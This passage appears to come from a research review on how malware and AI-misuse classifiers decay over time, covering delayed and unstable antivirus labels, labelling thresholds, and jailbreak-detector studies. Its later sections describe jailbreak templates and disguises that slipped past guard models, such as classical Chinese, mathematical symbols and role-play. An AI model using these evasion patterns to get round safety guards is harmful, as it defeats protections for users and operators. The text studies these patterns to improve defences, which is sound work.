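A company can respond to delayed labels by waiting. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) holds new samples back for a fixed time before storing them for retraining, so that their labels can stabilise. This reduces wrong labels but keeps the detector from learning from the newest samples, whose labels made the largest difference in Miller and colleagues' experiment. A company can also use the detector's own predictions as provisional labels, as *ADAPT* (2025) does. In Botacin and Gomes's simulations, provisional labels from a second classifier recovered part of the loss.

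Results outside security are less encouraging. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy fell significantly as labels arrived later. Leading methods for learning from the newest, still unlabelled data did no better than training on the labels that had arrived. Training more heavily on the older labelled examples that most resembled the new data did help.

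### The same error in vulnerability research

Labels for insecure code can arrive years after the code is written. Researchers train models to recognise insecure code using programs whose flaws are now public. Until someone found each flaw, the code counted as safe, and the corrected version, which often serves as the training example of safe code, did not exist.

In *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025) rebuilt four vulnerability datasets year by year, using only the labels known at each date. They trained five models on each year's version and tested them on code and labels from the following year. If the models were learning something useful, their scores should have risen as the data grew and the labels improved, but most models showed no consistent improvement.

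Unlike Miller and colleagues, Paramitha and colleagues restricted the test labels as well as the training labels. Their test shows how a model would have looked to its users at the time. But it also counts flagging a real flaw as an error if nobody had found the flaw yet, so it may underrate a model that finds flaws before human experts do. This could explain some of the missing improvement.

### Old prompts with new labels

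For a misuse classifier, the equivalent error is to train on old prompts with labels from a later policy or a stronger judge (a language model that assigns labels). Suppose a user disguises a harmful request as a story in March, and the judge in use at the time labels it harmless. In September, a better judge labels it harmful. If a researcher trains a classifier on the March prompts with the September labels and tests it on April prompts, the prompts are in the right order, but the training labels did not exist in April. A company training at the end of March would have used the original label and taught its classifier that this disguise was harmless.

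Developers do revise old labels in this way. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes having models vote on the labels in a guard model's training data, then using another language model as a teacher to refine them. This is sensible for building the best classifier for future use. It becomes leakage only if someone uses the revised labels to estimate how a classifier would have handled attacks at an earlier date.

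Later knowledge can also enter the training data without changing any label. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to write reasons for the existing labels in two safety datasets, including WildGuard's, and trained guard models on those reasons. A researcher who checked only the dates of the prompts and labels would miss this.

When a policy changes, the old label may have been correct under the rules at the time. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 50,000 social media posts about conflict between men and women, 10,000 of which have a different label after a policy change. Training a classifier on the new labels and testing it on the period before the change would give it credit for following rules that did not exist yet. The one-in-five share of changed labels is not an estimate for AI misuse, because the collection covers a single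 sensitive topic with four levels of risk, and Lu and colleagues built it to test how well moderation systems adapt.

No published study appears to have measured how much later labels inflate the scores of misuse classifiers. The effect could well be smaller than for malware. Miller and colleagues point out that people can label text by reading it, whereas labelling malware takes expert analysis. A plain request for help with a crime is recognisable on the day it arrives. Fresh human labels may also matter less for jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of human labels, then retrained it on its own labels, and it matched a detector that had real labels throughout. Delay is more likely to matter for well-disguised requests and for misuse spread over many conversations that each look harmless.

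## Antivirus engines that disagree and change their verdicts

The gold labels in malware studies are better than the labels available at the time, but they still come from antivirus engines. Miller and colleagues required four engines to flag a file, and a different threshold or a scan on a different day could have given some files the opposite label. Detectors are scored against the gold labels, so wrong ones distort the score even if every sample and training label is in chronological order.

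### Turning many verdicts into one label

Most methods of combining verdicts are versions of a weighted vote. Let *v*(*i*) be 1 if engine *i* flags the file and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w*(*i*) be the weight the researcher gives that engine. The file counts as malicious if

Σ *w*(*i*) × *v*(*i*) ≥ *t*, summed over every engine *i*

Threshold labelling gives every engine a weight of 1, so the sum is the number of flags. Researchers who rely on a few trusted engines give those a weight of 1 and all others 0. Other methods estimate the weights from data or train a model to combine the verdicts.

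The verdicts don't determine the right value of *t*, and researchers have chosen very different values. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) lists the rules used to label several well-known Android datasets.

| Dataset | An app is malicious if |
|---|---|
| Piggybacking | at least one engine flags it |
| Drebin | at least two of ten selected engines flag it |
| TESSERACT | at least four engines flag it |
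| AMD | at least half of the engines flag it |

One app in the Piggybacking dataset shows how much a label can depend on the labelling rule and the scan date. The dataset labels the app harmless, and no engine had flagged it when VirusTotal last scanned it, in 2013. Salem and colleagues became suspicious because another app in the dataset, labelled malicious, had the same code. They requested a new scan in 2018, and 17 engines flagged the app labelled harmless. Six months later, fewer than a fifth of the engines still did, and AVG, Kaspersky, McAfee and Microsoft were not among them. By then the app was malicious under the Piggybacking and TESSERACT rules but not under AMD's.

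*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 115 conference papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that clearly described their method, 82 used a threshold number of engines, and 50 labeled a file malicious if even one engine flagged it. Ten papers relied on engines with a good reputation but had no clear criterion for choosing them. One team trusted five engines, only two of which were among the ten that Drebin's creators had selected.

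Of the 115 papers, 104 used verdicts collected only once. A few research teams waited from ten days to more than two years before collecting verdicts.

A single engine's verdict is weak evidence. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) reports scans of two collections of programs with 59 engines. About 10% of the harmless programs in each collection had at least one flag, but only 11 across both had more than five.

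### Daily scans for 13 months

To see how verdicts change, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows program files that VirusTotal first received on August 31, 2018. They chose the files so that about half were flagged by at least one engine that day and the rest by none. They then had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days, except for 18 days lost to technical problems, and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

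They counted a label flip whenever an engine's verdict on a file differed from its previous one, and found 2,571,809 flips among about 342 million verdicts, a rate below 1%. But so many engines scanned each file that flips were hard to avoid. Files with at least one flip averaged 196. Every file that any engine flagged on the first day had at least one flip later, and 81% of the files with no flags that day received one later.

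Most flips (1,760,484, or 68%) were part of what Zhu and colleagues call a hazard, in which a verdict changes and then changes back the next day. If 1 means malicious and 0 harmless, the sequence 010 is a hazard with two flips. Hazards can follow one another directly. Over two weeks, the engine AegisLab gave one file the verdicts 00010101010010, which contain ten flips. A researcher who took a single snapshot of that file would have recorded a verdict that depended on the day.

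AegisLab produced 14% of all flips, more than any other engine. F-Secure, which was on lists of trusted engines that several researchers had compiled or cited, came second with 12%.

VirusTotal reports each engine's version and last update date, which helped the researchers infer why verdicts flipped. About 67% of flips followed an engine update. Many of these may be real corrections, made after the antivirus company learned more about a file. Another 3% probably came from updates that had not reached every machine. VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine, so a newer copy may scan a file one day and an older copy the next. This seems to explain most of the hazards that CrowdStrike's engine produced on 3,739 files on a single day.

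In 15% of flips, the engine changed its verdict even though its version and update date were the same, and Zhu and colleagues could not explain why. For the remaining 15%, they lacked the information to assign a cause.

Scanning a file on three consecutive days is enough to find and remove a simple hazard, but even by day 50, only 9% of files had reached the point after which no engine's verdict changed again during the study. Leaving out the 15 engines with the most flips raised the share of files that were stable from the first day from 9% to 43%, and keeping only the five engines with the fewest flips raised it to 88%. But choosing engines for stability can also select ones that detect nothing. One of those five, Avast-Mobile, labeled every file harmless.

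### How the threshold affects stability

A combined label changes only when the number of flags crosses the threshold. If one engine starts flagging a file the same day another stops, the total stays the same. The table shows how the combined labels changed over the 396 days.

| Threshold | Always harmless | Always malicious | Label changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
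| *t* = 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
| *t* = 40 | 53.3% | 16.5% | 30.2% |

Requiring a second engine to agree removed most of the instability. About 5,600 files were flagged at some point, but never by two engines on the same day. With a threshold of one, these files were labeled malicious whenever any engine flagged them, often only briefly. Removing the hazards cut the share of files with changing labels from 41.6% to 14.3%.

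High thresholds are unstable for a different reason. Many malicious files probably have about 40 flags, so a few changed verdicts can move them above or below the threshold. At *t* = 50, the combined label changed for 45% of files, compared with fewer than 10% for thresholds from 2 to 31.

These results support the moderate thresholds that many newer studies use, such as four for TESSERACT and five for EMBER2024. They also help to reconcile the finding that individual engines kept changing their verdicts after a year with the finding that a combined label can settle much sooner.

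The 41.6% depends on how Zhu and colleagues chose their sample, so it is not an estimate for VirusTotal as a whole. Of the 6,004 files whose label changed at *t* = 1, about 5,870 had no flags on the first day. Labels changed for 81% of the files that started with no flags, compared with about 2% of the others. A sample with a larger share of initially unflagged files would therefore have produced a higher figure.

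Zhu and colleagues also followed 2,071 Android apps for 46 days. Hazards again accounted for most flips (61%), but different engines produced them. Microsoft's engine produced 41% of the flips, so a list of unreliable engines made for Windows files may not suit Android.

### Stable labels can be wrong

A label that never changes may still be wrong. To test accuracy, Zhu and colleagues needed files they knew to be malicious or harmless without relying on an antivirus engine. They made 120 malicious files by obfuscating four known ransomware programs, which means rewriting the code to make its function harder to recognise. They also made 80 files by obfuscating two harmless programs, and built 156 ordinary harmless programs from source code.

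Thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well when the harmless programs were ordinary, but no threshold worked well when they were obfuscated. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one obfuscated harmless file, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Reaching a precision above 95% required a threshold between about 45 and 55, which caught only about half of the malware. Many engines apparently treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware, although legitimate companies also use it to protect their code.

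Trusting only well-known engines did not solve the problem. AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec were among the engines that flagged most of the obfuscated malware but also most of the obfuscated harmless files. Kaspersky did better on both. These rankings come from obfuscated versions of only six programs, and all the malware was ransomware, so they are little help in judging which engines are best in general. They are still good evidence that dozens of engines can make the same mistake.

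Engines can also all miss the same malware. *AndroTruth* (2025) presents a dataset of Android malware drawn from experts' technical reports. At least 42 engines flagged each sample of the Cookiethief family, but some samples of the Gigabud family received no flags. Any rule that counts flags would label those samples harmless.

Salem and colleagues checked thresholds against apps they had analysed by hand. On 100 apps from 2019, thresholds of three or four engines gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one or requiring half the engines to agree. But accuracy shifted noticeably within four months. VirusTotal also adds, removes and updates engines, so the best threshold may change from year to year.

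Maat, a proposed alternative to fixed thresholds, is a machine-learning model that combines the engines' verdicts. It labelled the hand-analysed apps more consistently than fixed thresholds did, but its training labels came largely from easy cases, namely malware that at least half the engines had flagged and harmless apps that none had flagged. A related study, *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), concludes that thresholds can label apps accurately despite their simplicity.

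*MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, takes a riskier approach to choosing a threshold. The researchers labelled the apps using several thresholds, trained a classifier on each version and recommended a threshold of four because it gave the best overall performance. This favours labels that are easy to predict from an app's features, which may not be the most accurate labels. For example, a threshold that excluded all well-disguised malware from the malicious class could raise the classifier's score by making the labels worse.

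### Engines that don't vote independently

A file can reach a threshold of four detections without four independent verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts were almost identical over time. The largest group consisted of BitDefender, ESET-NOD32, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. For an average pair in this group, the verdicts on 98% of files followed nearly the same course, often flipping on the same days. A mistake shared by all six engines would be enough to label a harmless file malicious at *t* = 4 or *t* = 5.

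The 98% includes many files on which agreement was easy, such as those that hardly any engine ever flagged. Even so, 49 of the 65 engines did not match any other this closely. Some of the others matched for obvious reasons. For instance, AVG and Avast belong to the same company, and ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine.

Zhu and colleagues counted how often one engine changed its verdict on a file within a week after another engine made the same change. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit followed other engines most often. They may have copied verdicts, or they may have reacted more slowly to the same outside information, such as a shared blocklist.

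Security companies do exchange such information. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security companies and services. Each program contacted unique web addresses, which let the researchers trace who received data about it. Only 17% of the companies shared what they had extracted, but four central ones collected and redistributed data on a large scale, and sharing often took hours or days. The experiment did not trace verdicts on VirusTotal, but it shows how one company's mistake could reach several engines at different times.

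Correlated engines also weaken methods that estimate weights from data. According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind assumed that engines decide independently. Under that assumption, six nearly identical verdicts look like strong confirmation, though they may contain little more information than one. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving correlated engines less weight. Joyce and colleagues took a similar precaution in EMBER2024 by counting only engines without known business ties, but ties can be hard to see from outside. Microsoft's and McAfee's engines were in the same group even though the companies are separate.

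### Labels that weakened after publication

Haque and colleagues labeled an app in LAMDA, their collection of Android apps, as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. They then compared the flags recorded for the malicious apps with more recent results. The table leaves out 2025, which has only 23 malicious apps. In the remaining cases, the number of flags had not changed.

| Year of app | Malicious apps | More flags now | Fewer flags now | Now labelled harmless |
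|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44,383 | 91.1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 2014 | 45,756 | 81.1% | 3.4% | 0.75% |
| 2016 | 45,134 | 59.7% | 16.6% | 0.39% |
| 2017 | 21,359 | 36.4% | 48.2% | 5.19% |
| 2018 | 39,350 | 44.6% | 39.0% | 3.16% |
| 2019 | 41,585 | 55.1% | 22.3% | 0.05% |
| 2020 | 46,355 | 44.8% | 8.5% | 0.05% |
| 2021 | 35,627 | 29.1% | 12.6% | 0.06% |
| 2022 | 41,648 | 25.1% | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| 2023 | 7,892 | 22.3% | 25.1% | 0.19% |
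| 2024 | 794 | 9.3% | 40.2% | 0.00% |

Only 0.8% of the malicious apps are now labelled harmless, but 79% of the relabelled apps date from 2017 and 2018. The number of flags fell by more than half for 24% of the malicious apps from 2017 and 19% of those from 2018, compared with less than 3% of those from 2016. Under LAMDA's rule, an app that dropped from five flags to two would qualify as neither malicious nor harmless.

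Uneven label quality can look like concept drift. LAMDA's detectors did much worse on apps from 2017 than on those from 2016. Some of the "malware" they missed may have been harmless, but this can explain only a small part of the decline. Even if the detectors had missed every 2017 app whose label has since changed from malware to harmless, those apps would have added only about five percentage points to the miss rate.

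The comparison covers only apps already counted as malicious, so it cannot show how many apps once considered harmless have gained flags. In Miller and colleagues' rescans of mostly Windows files, large gains in flags were far more common than large losses. The figures for recent years are also affected by how little time has passed, and the labels from those years may still change more.

### Leaving out the ambiguous files

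Haque and colleagues labeled an app harmless only if no engine flagged it, and discarded apps flagged by one, two or three engines. As in EMBER2024, removing hard cases makes the labels cleaner but can make a detector look better than it is.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 harmless apps and at least one engine flags 1,000 of them, the same 10% share as in the 2015 scans. A detector wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 apps that no engine flags, and 10% of the other 1,000 because those apps share features with malware. It raises 90 + 100 = 190 false alarms, so its false positive rate is 1.9%. If the researcher discards the 1,000 apps that engines flagged, the measured rate is 1%. The detector's error rates are invented, but the measured rate will be too low whenever the detector raises false alarms more often on the discarded apps than on the rest.

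Discarding files that few engines flag can also distort the detection rate. New or well-disguised malware often has few flags at first, so the discarded files can include the samples that a detector most needs to catch.

Raising the threshold leaves out even more apps. In LAMDA, 12% of the malicious apps had exactly four flags. Requiring ten would have removed 58% of the malware, and requiring 13 would have removed 70%. Detectors score higher on the APIGraph collection, which requires 15 flags, than on the collection that matches TESSERACT's, which requires four. Chow and colleagues suspect that the higher threshold is one reason, since malware that 15 engines recognise may be easier to detect.

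An experiment by Haque and colleagues gives mixed evidence on this point. They built ten versions of LAMDA, each with all the harmless apps but only the malware with one exact number of flags, from four to 13. On apps from the same period as the training data, LightGBM's F1 was 0.85 for malware with four flags and 0.86 for malware with ten, with no steady trend in between. Haque and colleagues conclude that the threshold has little effect on performance. However, malware with ten flags is less than half as common in LAMDA as malware with four. A smaller share of malware lowers F1, so similar scores could mean that the malware with ten flags was easier to detect. The experiment also left out apps with one to three flags, so it cannot show how much discarding them raises the scores.

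### Engines that help to set the ground truth

Researchers often compare a new detector with existing antivirus engines, using labels that those engines helped produce. Miller and colleagues point out that this is circular. When an engine wrongly flags a harmless file, its flag makes the file more likely to be labeled malicious, and the mistake may then count as a correct detection.

If the threshold is four and exactly three other engines flag a file, the verdict of the engine under test decides the label. The file is labeled malicious if that engine flags it and harmless if it doesn't, so the engine is right either way. More generally, an engine is automatically right about every file that exactly *t* − 1 other engines flag, where *t* is the threshold. At *t* = 1, no engine can have a false alarm, because any flag makes the label malicious. The same is true of LAMDA, in which every harmless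 app has zero flags, as long as the engines are scored on the verdicts that produced the labels.

Miller and colleagues considered leaving each engine's verdict out of the gold labels used to score that engine. They used the same labels throughout because removing the engines' advantage would only have made their own detector look better by comparison. Leaving out one engine would not have fully removed the circularity. Without BitDefender's verdict, the labels would still have included verdicts from ESET-NOD32, Emsisoft and GData, three engines from the group that nearly always agrees with it.

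A new detector does not contribute to the gold labels, but they can still inflate its score. If it is trained on labels from the same engines, it can learn their mistakes, such as treating all obfuscated programs as malware. Those mistakes then match the test labels and are scored as correct.

### The effect of wrong labels on a score

Suppose 5% of the labels in a test set of 10,000 files are wrong, and a detector classifies 99% of the files correctly. If the detector's errors are independent of the label errors, we can calculate its measured accuracy in two steps.

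- The detector is right about 9,900 files. The label is also right for 95% of these, so the detector gets credit for 9,405.
- The detector is wrong about 100 files. The label is wrong in the same way for 5% of these, so the detector gets undeserved credit for 5.

The measured accuracy is 9,410 out of 10,000, or 94.1%. A second detector that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%, although it is right about only 95% of the files. The worse detector would therefore score almost six percentage points higher.

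Real detectors usually fall between these two cases. Let *d* be the share of files the detector gets wrong, *e* the share with a wrong label, and *b* the share for which both are wrong. With only two possible answers, the detector and the label disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

measured accuracy = 1 − (*d* + *e* − 2*b*)

For the first detector, *d* = 0.01, *e* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.0005, which again gives 94.1%. Even if all its errors coincided with label errors, it could score at most 96%. A score above 96% on these labels would therefore indicate that a detector has an error rate above 1% and shares many of its errors with the labels.

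Smaller rates of labelling error also matter when a test allows very few false alarms. Suppose 1% of the files labelled harmless are really malware. A perfect detector would flag all of them, and its measured false positive rate would be 1%, twice the 0.5% at which Miller and colleagues reported their main results. To bring the measured rate down to 0.5%, its developers would have to make it miss real malware.

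Researchers sometimes have experts review the files on which a detector and the labels disagree. This can correct many unfair penalties, but it misses the files that both get wrong in the same way, because the detector and the labels agree on them. To estimate *b*, the experts also need to check a random sample of the files on which the two agree.

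## Jailbreak detectors tested on later attacks

Malware detectors miss more malware as their training data ages. To test whether misuse classifiers decay similarly, researchers need harmful prompts with dates, which few collections have. The most detailed evidence comes from JailbreaksOverTime, Piet and colleagues' dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

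The dataset covers only general-purpose, human-written jailbreak templates that work in a single message. Each template has a gap for the user's harmful request. Piet and colleagues left out attacks that unfold over several messages, prompts written for one particular request, and jailbreaks found by automated search.

### Dating jailbreaks by votes

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site. Votes show how popular a template was on a given day, but not how many people used it, so the researchers had to simulate its use.

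They treated each template as new on the day it gained the most votes and ignored its earlier history. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day in the period. Each draw had an equal chance of coming from a novice or an experienced user. Novices chose a template with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and experienced users chose in proportion to how fast its votes were rising.

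Suppose template A has 300 votes and gains 2 a day, while template B has 100 and gains 8. A novice picks A 75% of the time and an experienced user picks it 20% of the time, so if the two kinds of user are equally common, A is picked 47.5% of the time. B is slightly more likely to appear in the data despite having fewer votes, because it is gaining them faster.

The researchers gave each drawn template a different harmful request, so a detector could not succeed by memorising requests. They also relabelled JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from online forums, by hand and then added 900 jailbreaks from it. The harmless prompts come from WildChat's logs of real conversations, in which the researchers also found 54 jailbreaks.

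### Nine months without an update

Piet and colleagues built the detector by training Llama 3.2, an open language model from Meta, to classify prompts. They trained it on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The direction of this change is credible, because the detector's confidence in its correct flags also fell gradually over the period, but the size of the change is much less certain. The last month contains about 280 simulated jailbreaks and, if the JailbreakHub prompts are spread evenly over the period, about 90 of those. A miss rate of 5.5% would be about 20 missed prompts, and one or two popular templates could account for all of them. The false positive rate is just as sensitive to a few cases, since 0.1% of all the harmless prompts is also about 20.

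The unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period. Piet and colleagues repeated this experiment ten times with different random seeds and report a margin of ±2 percentage points. The monthly figures come from a single run.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Weekly retraining removed almost all the decay. With human labels for every prompt, detection at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 95.8% to 99.7%. The detector did equally well without any new human labels. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on all the prompts collected to that point, treating those labels as correct.

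Imperfect labels did far more harm in malware detection, where they lowered the detection rate of Miller and colleagues' detector, which also retrained every week, by 19 percentage points. The human labels in JailbreaksOverTime are like gold labels because the researchers assigned them afterwards and made them available without delay. The jailbreak detector's own labels were nearly as accurate because the templates changed slowly. A detector that recognises most of this week's jailbreaks can label them correctly to train next week's version.

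Another part of the difference may be that malware authors can test new files against the engines that supply the labels, while Piet and colleagues' experiment has no attackers testing jailbreaks against the detector.

Retraining the detector on its own labels also worked only under favourable conditions. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate with weekly retraining. TinyLlama is a language model about a third the size of the main detector. For the last row, the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged Llama model.

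| Detector and first human labels | Never retrained | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Main detector, one week | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| TinyLlama, one month | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Small classifier, one month | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Retraining a detector on its own labels matched continued human labelling only for the main detector with a full month of human labels. In the other three cases, it left the detector 2 to 5 points behind, about where it would have been without retraining. As in the malware example of file A, the likely cause is that the detector labels the jailbreaks it misses as harmless and then trains on those labels.

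The main detector also performed worse with less training data or less frequent retraining. When it was retrained on only the half of the data where its predictions were least confident, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. When it started with one week of labels and was retrained every two months, it did no better at a 0.3% false positive rate than a detector that was never updated.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

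A detector that labels its own training data can adapt to gradual change but may miss an entirely new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that ignores what a jailbreak looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request and checks whether the reusable part also makes a model answer other harmful requests. If that part works for many kinds of harm, the monitor flags it as a general-purpose jailbreak.

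At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 18.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector missed 0.2% at the same rate. The monitor also has to wait for an answer, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for human analysts than to blocking them.

The monitor outperformed the retrained detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% for one method and 79% for the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. A 99.7% detection rate on later jailbreaks of a familiar kind evidently does not predict how well a detector will handle an unfamiliar kind.

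### Repeated templates and other limits

The simulation drew its 3,000 jailbreaks from a pool of only 76 templates and used 74 of them. Each of those 74 appears about 40 times on average, with a different request each time. A detector that is retrained weekly will usually have been trained on a template before being tested on most of the jailbreaks that use it.

The 99.7% therefore mostly measures how well the detector recognises templates already in circulation. This is not time leakage, because the earlier copies do come first, and it may be realistic, since people who want a jailbreak often copy a popular one. The published results do not give a separate detection rate for templates in their first week, which would better measure how well it detects new ones.

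The language model underneath the detector may be a less obvious source of time leakage. Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, after every jailbreak in the dataset had appeared. Popular jailbreaks were on public websites by then, so Llama's original training data may have included some of them, along with discussions of how they worked, before Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month of data. A detector built in March 2023 could not have benefited from that text. Nobody has measured the effect, but it would make the decay look smaller than it was.

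The two classes also come from different sources, with nearly all the jailbreaks taken from sites where people share them and the harmless prompts from chat logs. Chow and colleagues' experiment with app markets showed that a detector can use such a difference to tell the classes apart. Piet and colleagues discarded JailbreakHub's harmless prompts, many of them for role-play, because they did not represent ordinary use. This was reasonable, but it removed harmless prompts that a detector might easily have mistaken for jailbreaks.

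The data end in December 2023, so they cannot show how quickly attacks changed after that. The attackers in the data had adapted somewhat to the language models of 2023, but not to this detector.

### Comparing the decay with malware

On the Android apps in LAMDA, the share of malware that Haque and colleagues' detector missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5%. That is an increase of about 49 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the jailbreak detector. But the two miss rates grew by almost the same factor, about 30-fold for malware and 28-fold for jailbreaks.

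The results support the claim that both kinds of detector decay, but neither comparison is fair enough to show which decays faster. The malware test covers apps from two to three years after the training period, while the jailbreak test covers nine months. The malware detector had a false positive rate of about 2%, and the jailbreak detector was held to 0.1%. The malware detector is a set of decision trees trained only on labelled apps, while the jailbreak detector is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The jailbreak test also repeats its templates many times.

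Detection rates at a fixed false positive rate also don't show whether a classifier has started to raise more false alarms. A company has to choose its threshold in advance, and new harmless traffic may trigger more false alarms than expected. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors so that they would flag 5% of a collection of harmless written instructions. For a detector called MTK, which uses a language model's internal activity, the same thresholds flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Setting the thresholds on real traffic controlled false alarms better, but showed that some detectors with a high AUC caught few attacks of certain kinds. The study compared prompts from different sources rather than different dates, but a change in users over time could have the same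 effect.

A classifier can fail even when the prompts stay the same. Some safety classifiers take as input another model's embeddings, the numbers that model uses to represent a text. According to *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), small updates to that model can break such a classifier without any visible warning. The paper recommends retraining the classifier after every update and not relying on its confidence scores to reveal the failure.

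### A guard model in use in 2026

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a commercial guard model that the security company Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026. Between April and June, Sangfor found 15 new threats that the model was not handling, and the study examines six of them. Three are ways of disguising a request, and three are harmful topics that the model had not been trained to flag.

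For each threat, Sangfor's staff confirmed the problem and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then generated about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and the company trained a new version of the guard model. The table lists the threats in the order Sangfor dealt with them and gives F1 from 0 to 100.

| Threat | Version of March 30 | Version just before the update | Updated version |
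|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| False claims about physical dangers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates for earlier threats raised F1 on later ones by only 3 to 11 points, while an update aimed at the later threat itself raised it much more. In JailbreaksOverTime, by contrast, ordinary weekly retraining was enough, probably because most of the "new" jailbreaks were copies of templates the detector had already encountered.

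These figures don't measure a rate of decay, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that the guard model was known to handle badly and left out the new attacks that it caught. For the three harmful topics, the main change was in what the company wanted its model to flag. The scores after each update come from prompts much like the examples that guided the training. The final model scored slightly lower on published versions of the three disguises, with F1 scores of 92 to 97. Several of the researchers also work for Sangfor, which sells the product.

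F1 also doesn't distinguish between missing harmful prompts and flagging harmless ones. The March version caught only 43% of harmful gambling prompts. It caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Old malware detectors mostly missed malware, while this guard model sometimes flagged harmless prompts because their style was unfamiliar. Retraining the model on its own labels would have reinforced both kinds of error.

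Public benchmarks showed almost none of this. On six general safety benchmarks, the first and last versions of the guard model differed by at most about 3 points. A company that tracked only those scores would have had little reason to update its guard model, even though the model's F1 on one new threat was 22.

### Attacks from unseen sources

Even when attacks are undated, researchers can test a classifier on types of attack that were missing from its training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts disguised in three ways it had not been trained on.

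*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The best model overall, a version of Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The published error rates imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones. The public set includes 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, but this difference therefore explains little of the drop in accuracy.

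Age does not explain the gap either. Young wrote the new prompts to resemble ordinary requests from researchers and businesses, which makes them harder to detect than most public jailbreaks. The right label for some of them is also debatable. One published example asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), and many companies would want their model to answer it.

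Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, approach the problem differently. Their system watches a stream of attack prompts and tries to notice when the attacks no longer come from any known source, where a source is one attack method used against one language model. For each known source *k*, the system stores *n* example prompts and measures how far each lies from the centre of the group, based on the language model's internal activity. It then gives a new prompt *x* the value

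*p*(*k*, *x*) = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far from the centre as *x*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

A low *p* is evidence that *x* does not come from source *k*. With 99 stored prompts, a new prompt farther out than all of them gets 1/100, and one in the middle gets about 1/2. For each known source, the system averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts, then takes the smallest of these averages. This minimum is high only if the recent prompts fit no known source well. The system raises an alarm when the minimum stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

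Qian and colleagues tested this on eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. Each test stream switched to the unknown source halfway through its 1,000 prompts. The system raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8% of streams. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream raised one in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. The detection rates are uncertain, with intervals of 34% to 63% and 49% to 79%, because they depend on only eleven methods.

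The missed sources were mostly those whose prompts had internal representations in the language model similar to those of a known source. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between separation from known sources in these representations and the detection rate was 0.98. Attacks that resemble known ones may be easier for an ordinary classifier to catch, but the correlation alone does not show that.

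In a separate experiment with one language model, Qian and colleagues added the two systems to existing jailbreak detectors. Used alone, the detector MTK stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 stopped 30.4%. Sending every prompt after an alarm for stricter review raised these figures by 7 to 10 percentage points. The streams contained only attacks, so the experiment does not show how many harmless users would face extra checks.

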